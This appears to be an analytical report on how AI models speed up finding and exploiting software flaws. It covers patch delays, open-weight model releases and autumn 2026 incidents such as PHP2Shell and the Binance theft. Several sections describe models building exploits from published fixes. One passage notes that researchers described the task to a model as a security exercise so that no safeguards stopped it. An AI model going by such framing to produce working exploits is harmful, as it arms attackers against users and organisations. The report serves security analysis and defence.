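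How long the informed states keep their advantage depends mostly on how fast everyone else migrates. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating in the first half of 2027. Britain's highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic and that people whose devices update automatically will get the protection without doing anything. A hospital whose equipment is hard to update will have to replace it or leave its data readable to anyone who knows the method.

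## Turning a discovered flaw into protection

To turn a discovered flaw into protection, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, write and release a fix, and install it on every affected machine. Stronger models have sped up the search for flaws far more than most of these later steps, so attackers can often still use flaws that defenders found months ago.

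### Checking and reporting

Maintainers have to read every report, including the wrong ones. At curl, a data-transfer program used in many other products, the share of valid reports fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that many people who submitted AI-written reports could not answer maintainers' questions about them.

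The reports to curl then improved. After the rewards ended, submissions rose and the share describing real flaws passed its 2024 level (Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*). This caused a different problem, because maintainers have to repair real flaws rather than just close the reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, expects some projects to struggle with the backlog unless they find more maintainers. He warns that attackers can meanwhile find the same problems with the same tools.

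Evaluating a single report can take hours or days, according to *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) by CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. Many reports describe minor problems, such as an attack that works only for someone who already controls the machine, but some describe serious flaws. The Linux kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day in the spring. At four hours each, checking them would take 140 to 280 hours a week, the full-time work of three and a half to seven people. Few projects have that many people. Resilient Cyber cites a survey in which 60% of open-source maintainers were unpaid, and 61% of the unpaid ones worked alone.

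Outside review reduces this work but doesn't replace it. Security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but that figure includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity notes that of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported in curl, only one was a security flaw, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but maintainers have good reason to repeat the checks.

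By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but it protects them only if attackers don't find the flaw on their own or work it out from the fix.

### Writing the repair

In May, Anthropic reported that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix. That average can include only fixed flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 severe ones Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were less than 90 days old, it had probably missed some fixes, and maintainers were already overloaded.

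The low repair rate no longer has much to do with how recent the reports are. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by late May and knew of 629 fixes in early November. Even if all those fixes were for flaws reported by May, maintainers had repaired only 39% of that group after more than five months, not counting fixes Anthropic missed.

In August 2025, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argued in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the speed of writing fixes was not what held most defenders back. They cited Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, which reported that software makers met its deadline for fixing 96.9% of the flaws it found. Repair has since become a serious bottleneck for volunteer projects.

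Models can write patches too, but not yet reliably. A security research group at 1Password had models write 6,080 patches for six real flaws, and only 26% removed the flaw without changing how the program behaved (noze's *Model-generated patches*). The test covered only six flaws, so the rate could be quite different for other software.

Google gets much more out of models by building a process around them. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how AI agents propose several repairs for a flaw in Chrome, other agents criticize the repairs and write tests, and a developer reviews the result. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. A volunteer could run similar agents but would still have to review the result.

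### Release and installation

Users can wait weeks for a finished repair. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine took a median of 19 days to go from the public code to a release. Google says it takes one or two days to check and repair a Chrome flaw, then test and release the fix, though less urgent fixes can take weeks to reach the main version. Users then have to restart the browser, which they often put off.

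Organizations with many computers take longer. Companies that use Microsoft's Autopatch service typically get a Windows update to 90% of their machines within seven days, and the service forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think this is faster than usual. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organizations and found that they took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw completely, up from 32 a year earlier. According to CyberScoop, they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38%.

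This decline occurred because defenders had more to fix. AI-equipped attackers don't explain it, since the data predate the surge in AI-found flaws (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026)). *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyzed more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys. Over four years, detections of listed flaws on customers' systems grew from 69 million to 527 million. Customers fixed more of these cases than ever, and the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. That figure appears to measure single cases, whereas Verizon's 43 days measures how long an organization takes to fully repair a flaw.

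Even so, customers had fixed 65% of the 2025 cases four weeks after the flaw joined the list, and they might never get much beyond 91%. Qualys sells software that automates this work, so it has an interest in showing that manual patching can't keep up. Still, its figures suggest how hard it would be to reach the 87.5% break-even share in the earlier illustration, since these were the flaws customers had the most reason to fix.

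Fixes take longer to reach equipment that contains other companies' software. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed let attackers steal sensitive data from servers that used OpenSSL, a common encryption library. The repair was simple, and website owners could install it quickly. But the makers of industrial control systems and network equipment first had to build it into their own products and test them, which took weeks. If the maker had gone out of business, its customers never got a fix.

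| System | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Checking, repairing, testing and releasing a fix | 1 to 2 days |
| Windows with Autopatch | Getting an update to 90% of machines | 7 days |
| Firefox, early 2026 | Public fix to release | 19 days (median) |
| Organizations in Verizon's study | Fixing a flaw completely | 43 days (median) |
| Industrial products with Heartbleed | Supplier's update | Weeks, or never |
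| Hospital systems | Installing a fix | 471 days (average) |

These figures cover different stages and can't simply be ranked, but that difference can't explain such a large gap between a browser and a hospital. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial systems often have fixed maintenance periods, software that only the vendor can change, or contracts that require them to stay running. A better model doesn't remove any of these constraints.

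### What a published fix gives away

Installing fixes slowly used to be less dangerous because attackers were slow too. An expert had to spend time working out which flaw a fix had repaired and how to exploit it. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

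Xiao and colleagues tested how much of that time a model saves. From the 18 Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. It finished the first within an hour. Mozilla had released the fix for that flaw 18 days after making the fix public. The exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, so a real attacker would also have to get past the browser's other protections.

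Mythos Preview did nearly as well with Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. It produced complete exploits for eight of 21 flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of those and built a complete exploit for one. Companies that use such ratings to decide which fixes to install first may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

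Those tests used a restricted model with its safeguards off. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could do similar work against a complete browser. They gave it a series of Firefox versions and asked it to look for fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet released. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model had simple tools and the information public on the release day, and it worked without help after the first instruction.

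GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions tested, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each time, it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. A criminal could have used the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. The fastest attack took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues had described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

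People who installed every update immediately were still vulnerable, because the attacks targeted the newest version. Mozilla was releasing a version about once a week, so an attacker who started on release day and took the full 48 hours would have had roughly five days before the next release.

Six successes out of six may overstate how easily this would work again. Attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Their Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, which is a lot for the unsophisticated hacker their setup was meant to imitate. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Google moves severe fixes directly into the version people are using, which may have left the model with fewer unreleased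 fixes to study. Ament and colleagues don't draw conclusions about the overall balance between attack and defense.

The experiment shows how a defender's early search can help attackers. When Google fixed 1,072 bugs in two versions of Chrome, it put the repairs into public code. Some would be useless to an attacker, and picking out the useful ones used to take skill. Mozilla describes its security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 recognized them as security fixes.

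A fix can also point to flaws that it doesn't repair. In July 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, that it didn't believe anyone had exploited. Days later, Chinese state hackers began attacking through a similar flaw that was still unfixed. Murphy and Stone expect this to happen more often, because programmers tend to repeat a mistake in several places and a model can search for every instance at once.

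### Closing the patch gap

Software makers can keep a fix private until they are ready to release it. Mozilla already restricts access to reports of fixed security bugs for a period (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1*, 2026), and Google may do so until most users have the fix (Google, 2026), but neither measure hides the changed code. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fix private as well, which is harder for open-source projects because outsiders help to review and test changes.

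Keeping a flaw private works only until the update is released. Attackers can then study the updated program, even without its source code, as the Windows results show. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any machine on Autopatch received the update. Epoch hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same, but expects them to improve.

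More frequent releases shorten the time before a public fix reaches users. In May, Meehan (2026) announced in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that Mozilla would update Firefox every week instead of every two weeks, because finished fixes had been waiting weeks for release. Mozilla has since moved to a new major version every two weeks (TechSpot). Google is making the same change, with weekly security updates, and is testing two a week.

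A simple calculation shows what this achieves. Suppose fixes become public at random times, each goes into the next release, and attackers start work immediately. If releases come every L days and an attacker needs d days to build an exploit, the exploit is usable before the release for an average of (L − d)² / 2L days:

| Time between releases | Attacker needs 48 hours | Attacker needs 12 hours |
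|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| 1 week | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| Half a week | 0.3 days | 1.3 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases removes most of the exposure, whichever attacker the maker faces. Moving from weekly to twice-weekly releases helps much more against the slower attacker than against the faster one. These comparisons exclude the time users take to install the release.

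Automatic updates deal with that part. Chrome has downloaded its updates in the background since 2008, and on Macs it now restarts by itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also working on replacing parts of the browser while it runs, so that most updates won't need a restart.

Frequent updates are less useful to organizations that must test each one. Google offers them a version of Chrome that updates less often, and they benefit more from a monthly schedule than a weekly one. If a hospital needs three weeks to test an update, switching from monthly to weekly updates may only lengthen its queue.

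### The organizations that lag behind

Murphy and Stone's paper is about these trailing-edge organizations, which they contrast with companies like Google that invest heavily in defense and can change their systems quickly. Their main claim is that the offense-defense balance matters little to organizations that don't respond when attackers become stronger.

This neglect has been fairly rational so far, because the few skilled attackers usually overlook small firms. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after an attack.

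Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by making each additional attack cheaper and by letting people with little training launch their own. Investigators may also find it harder to trace attacks that show no sign of human habits. Attackers can use a published fix to build an attack sooner, and can quickly find the machines that lack the fix. By the time an organization meets today's standard for installing fixes, that standard may be too slow.

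Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, shows how a large company can end up in this group. On March 6, 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US government warned Equifax, which alerted its staff and began installing the fix at once, but they missed one application in an old part of its systems. Attackers got in through that application on May 13 and took records on about 148 million Americans in the 76 days before Equifax noticed.

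An AI system that kept an inventory of Equifax's software might well have found the forgotten application. But an internal audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching years earlier, and the company had implemented neither. Its security and computing staff reported to different executives and communicated poorly. Equifax needed someone with the authority to make the repairs more than it needed a better way to find problems.

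The paper relies on surveys and individual cases, and it appeared before the models that would test its forecasts. Its prediction about published fixes has held up well in the Firefox and Windows experiments. Its prediction of many more attacks on obscure targets is less certain, because criminals still have to turn a break-in into money. Murphy and Stone also consider whether attackers might hold back to avoid provoking governments, but they doubt that this restraint would last once many more people could attack.

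### How far suppliers can protect everyone else

The natural reply is that a small clinic doesn't need to be good at security if its suppliers are. A company that runs software on its own servers can fix it for all its customers at once, and a browser can update itself. Murphy and Stone accept much of this. They write that cloud products get fixes faster than software on customers' own machines, and recommend choosing vendors with a good security record over running poorly maintained systems in-house. For a clinic that keeps its email and patient records in the cloud, the supplier's access to a strong model matters far more than the clinic's own.

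Suppliers depend on other suppliers, though. Chrome uses more than 2,300 components from outside Google, and about 1,700 of them reach users in some form. Google has the resources to track them all and is automating their updates. The Heartbleed delays came from companies that were slower to track and update their components, and their customers had to wait for them.

Central protection also doesn't cover systems that customers run themselves. The developers of Struts had already published a fix when attackers reached Equifax, but they couldn't install it on Equifax's server. The same limit applies to custom programs and to equipment that a hospital or factory can't easily replace. A hospital may have a fully patched records system in the cloud and a scanner on the same network that nobody has updated in a year.

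Moving such systems to a supplier would help, but it costs money and can take years. CSIS expects large technology companies to improve their users' defenses out of self-interest, while small businesses, local utilities, old industrial systems and open-source projects will need outside funding and expertise. Murphy and Stone suggest that governments subsidize security audits for small organizations and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. Lawsuits would put more pressure on a company like Equifax than on a clinic with no money for security.

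The reply therefore works for software that updates itself or runs on a supplier's servers. It fails for much of the equipment at trailing-edge organizations. Even if defenders find a flaw early, attackers can read the published fix long before these organizations install it.

### Protection that has to be manufactured

Mozilla can send a Firefox update to 200 million users at almost no cost, but even the best-equipped defender can't distribute biological protection that way. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. Factories also had to make every dose, and clinics had to store and inject it. A model that designed vaccines in minutes would have saved Moderna only a few days, so it would have done little to offset the attackers' advantage suggested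 in the International AI Safety Report 2026.

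## What happened after a comparable open model was released

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026. Anyone with the hardware could then run a model nearly as good at writing exploits as the one Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners in April. A rush of severe software flaws and a $6.3 billion theft followed in the autumn. No available evidence links either to GLM-5.3, and the evidence so far fits a steady rise in attacks better than a sudden disaster.

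### What people expected

The strongest warnings date from the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several of them. On April 7 Anthropic wrote that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers new exploits for essentially all software, and that "it would be chaos". On April 10 the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

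Google's forecast was milder. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expected AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk".

In August the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models as attackers on a realistic company network. Only Mythos could carry out a whole attack, but 17 of the 18 broke in. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urged the United States to act before adversaries could use such abilities at scale. The firm does cybersecurity work for the US government, so it benefits if officials share its urgency.

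Others expected much less to change. Saxe had argued in July that skilled attackers could already break into systems by traditional means. On September 16 the security writer Adrian Sanabria reported seeing little sign that attackers were commonly using AI to create new exploits, and in early October Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, claimed that the world would have coped with an open Mythos. Sanabria and Lambert wrote after the weights came out and could already see that nothing dramatic had happened in the first few weeks.

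The two sides were also talking about different situations. The April warnings were about attackers getting Mythos almost immediately, but defenders had a head start with Mythos Preview by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. A quiet autumn could therefore mean either that the warnings were exaggerated or that the head start worked.

### Attacks were already increasing

Disclosed flaws, exploited flaws, intrusions and damage are easy to confuse. Researchers disclose far more flaws than attackers exploit. One exploited flaw may let attackers into a single computer or thousands, and an intrusion may cost its victim almost nothing or billions of dollars.

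Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted the first two from January 2025 to August 2026, which makes its figures a useful baseline. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but the number they exploited was rising too:

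| Exploited flaws, monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Rated high risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Exploited before a fix was public (zero-days) | 8 | 11 |

If the totals include the zero-days, attackers went from exploiting fewer than three already-fixed flaws a month to between six and seven. Google's researchers think AI may make it easier to turn patches and announcements into exploits. They also describe a case in which a defender's AI, Hacktron's research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week, stealing data and installing malicious programs.

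Criminals had also begun to use AI to find software flaws. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported what Google called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but the criminals' mistakes probably spoiled their plan for a mass attack.

All of this happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If exploitation kept rising in the autumn, the model may have contributed, but the increase had started without it.

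### Black October

On October 21 and 22, so many severe flaws and break-ins became public that people started calling the month "Black October". Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter, lists new flaws in PHP, GitLab, Node.js and NGINX, which many websites depend on. It also lists a version of the AI tool LiteLLM that contained a password stealer, and the theft of 321,810 accounts from the hosting company Zeabur. The list includes both flaws that somebody had found and fixed and attacks that had already succeeded.

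The most alarming case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found them separately using closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was working in an OpenAI program for repairing open-source software. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers didn't fix it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. The researchers used AI to build an exploit for it.

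Calif and Wiz were defenders who reported what they found, so PHP2Shell began as a success for early search. But the disclosure went wrong. The developers had planned to publish the fix on October 22, but on October 20 somebody revealed on a public forum that the flaws existed, so they moved the release forward by a day. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for letting out a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock writes that attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the official fix came out.

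Many servers could not get that fix. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) cites a count of about 884,000 internet-facing machines running versions of PHP that the language's developers no longer patch. That was 59% of the machines that revealed their PHP version. Attackers soon found vulnerable machines among them, though the count doesn't show how many were vulnerable.

On October 25 the Israeli security firm Dream observed an attack on firewalls that ran one of these unsupported versions, PHP 8.0.30. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attacker found about 19,000 exposed firewalls, got version information from about 5,000 of them, and narrowed those to 240 targets in four countries. The attacker took complete control of 25, including three in a network affiliated with the US government, and stole login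 details there. The attack combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May.

Dream, which suspects a group linked to China, found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested AI assistance. GLM-5.3 was not among the models Dream identified. The exploit was a private version built for these firewalls. A capable model speeds up that kind of work, but finding several AI tools doesn't show which of them wrote the exploit, or how much of it a person wrote.

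Another reported PHP2Shell intrusion shows that early accounts can be unreliable. The security firm Palo Alto Networks said attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency and reached password hashes and two-factor secrets within two hours. It inferred that an AI agent was involved, partly because the commands labeled their output in a way that a program could easily read. The company then withdrew the link to PHP2Shell, according to an update to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The intrusion was real, but the company could no longer confirm how the attackers had got in.

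GitLab, a service that many companies use to store and build their code, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It affected self-managed versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Somebody soon tried to use it against Alpine Linux, a volunteer-run operating system project, which rebuilt its server in response. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project had found that upgrading GitLab alone did not remove the flaw, because the faulty code was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on.

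### The Binance theft

On October 29, thieves stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the largest known loss of the autumn. The theft had little to do with newly discovered flaws. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's account.

The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they approached another engineer who was looking for a job, put him through several rounds of fake interviews, and sent him a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run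 a malicious script and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover customers' losses.

The theft is evidence that AI tools inside a company can help an intruder who is already there. It is poor evidence about GLM-5.3, because the operation started more than two months before the weights came out and, in Binance's account, relied on deceived employees and stolen credentials. The thieves may have used AI to write their messages or malware, but Binance's account doesn't establish that they did.

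| Event | Who found the flaw | AI used to find it | AI used in attacks | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Calif and Wiz | GPT-5.6 Sol; Gemini 4 Argon | Signs of Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi | 25 servers taken over; login details stolen |
| GitLab, October | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Attempted attack on Alpine Linux, which rebuilt its server |
| Binance | No new flaw reported | None reported | Binance's own internal tool | $6.3 billion stolen, $2.85 billion of it frozen or intercepted |

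### More disclosures, and more work

A rise in disclosures can be good news, because many of the flaws in the autumn's totals had been in the code for years before anyone reported them. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research arm, expect the surge to end once AI has checked old code and is being used to check new code before release. They compare it to the rise in reports of "format string" flaws, a type that researchers first recognized in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws rose until 2005 and then declined.

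*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that disclosures rose 105% from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack rose 37%. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers used therefore fell by about a third. But that share can fall just because researchers report thousands of flaws that no attacker would have bothered with. Companies have to defend themselves against the flaws attackers do use, and the number of those flaws rose.

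Microsoft's monthly updates show how much extra work this makes. The company averaged about 100 advisories a month before June 2026, but published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. When Talos counted, attackers had exploited three of September's flaws and one of October's. Nobody knew in advance which four of the 2,390 would be exploited, so security teams could not concentrate on those alone.

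Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that Black October also strained the people who respond to break-ins, and comments that this "seems like the system working". He is right that busy responders are better than none, but a team that spends a week checking every server for PHP2Shell has less time for other repairs.

### Old flaws are often enough

*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) suggests that a powerful new model might change little at first because most criminals want easy money. If years-old flaws still get them into enough companies, they don't need to pay for computing power and learn to make new exploits. Talos's figures support this explanation, since more than a third of the flaws under attack in 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

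Sanabria overstated his case when he wrote that zero-day use had not increased. Google's figures, published two weeks later, show a rise from eight to eleven a month. His argument still holds because it is about opportunistic criminals, and much of the increase may come from spies and other patient attackers.

It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because criminals who never look for a zero-day can still use a model to exploit the flaws that newly published fixes reveal. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026).

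Attackers clearly use AI, but mostly for things other than finding new flaws. Sanabria lists writing better phishing messages, copying websites and carrying out some steps of a break-in. According to Le Fil IA, Microsoft says a China-aligned group used a freely available AI hacking framework against more than 2,250 organizations that use its Microsoft 365 service. The group made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. The attack's speed came from automation rather than a newly discovered flaw.

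AI appeared in just 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked from July to September (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The true share is probably higher, because investigators can rarely tell from a phishing message or script whether someone used AI to write it. Dream could name the attacker's tools only because it had recovered files from the attacker's machines, and most investigators never see such files.

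Counting public exploit code doesn't help much either. The security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% above the previous year's. But Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, found that fake AI-written exploits had become common and that many of the projects his team rejected contained no exploit code.

Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack by itself. He thought a cost in the tens of thousands of dollars might deter them until open-weight models could reliably carry out such attacks. Epoch's Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each after the initial research, which suggests that cost won't deter criminals for long.

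### Three months is a short test

An attack that began in September may not be discovered until the following year. Binance's intruders took about five months to get from the first infected computer to the theft. Suppose attackers began new intrusions at a steady rate from September 1, victims took an average of five months to discover them, and each undiscovered intrusion had the same chance of discovery every day. Victims would then have found only about 26% of the intrusions by December 5. If the average were 76 days, the time Equifax took to discover its breach, they would have found about 43%.

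The official counts also lag. The US government adds a flaw to its list only when it has evidence that the flaw has been used in an attack, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its numbers change as investigators uncover past incidents. Talos published its figures on October 20, the day before PHP's fix came out, and Rapid7's quarterly figures cover only about a month after the release of GLM-5.3.

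Even a complete count might not reveal a substantial effect. At the earlier rate of 17.6 exploited flaws a month, the expected total for three months is about 53, but the actual total could easily be 14 higher or lower by chance. GLM-5.3 could therefore have increased exploitation by a quarter without the total looking unusual. It would be even harder to tell how much of any increase was due to GLM-5.3, because exploitation was already rising and vetted defenders and attackers were both getting other new models.

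The evidence from September and October counts against the prediction that the release would let criminals shut down hospitals, banks and power companies across many countries within weeks. An effect that large would be obvious without careful statistics. The evidence can't distinguish a modest increase in attacks caused by GLM-5.3 from one that would have happened anyway, and it provides very little information about slow, quiet espionage.

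### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

In early October, a little over a month after the weights came out, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that "there's little public evidence that much has changed". He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected existing trends to accelerate and thought that people who predicted crippling attacks were "set up to be wrong".

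After PHP2Shell, critics sent Lambert what he called a "pretty consistent barrage" of feedback. By October 25, he and his colleague Florian Brand were discussing whether they had been wrong about open-weight models in a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). Some critics objected that AI safety advocates had never predicted a true disaster, and Lambert answered with the April quotations. Wiblin's words fit Lambert's description, but Anthropic had written only that the fallout could be severe, which is compatible with much of what happened.

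On October 30 Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it", and that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" understates the change for anyone who had not expected turbulence. He now predicted an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software, and gave more credit to people who had warned of instability without forecasting catastrophe. So far, he wrote, the chaos had affected only those who run large digital products. He added that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

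He was also cautious about Binance, because cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years. His caution is justified and also applies to PHP2Shell. Defenders using closed models found those flaws, so critics can't count the discovery as harm from an open model. The firewall attack is better evidence for the critics, because an attacker with AI tools exploited a new flaw within days. But the models Dream identified were not GLM-5.3, and the known harm was limited to 25 servers.

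The weaker part of Lambert's argument is the inference from GLM-5.3 in August to Mythos in April. An open Mythos in April would have reached attackers before Glasswing's partners had used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Defenders outside the program would also have had the model months earlier, which might have partly made up for this, at least for those able to fix their own software. The events of the autumn can't settle the question, because attackers then faced defenders who had already had nearly five months with Mythos, and an accidental release in April would have given those defenders no head start.
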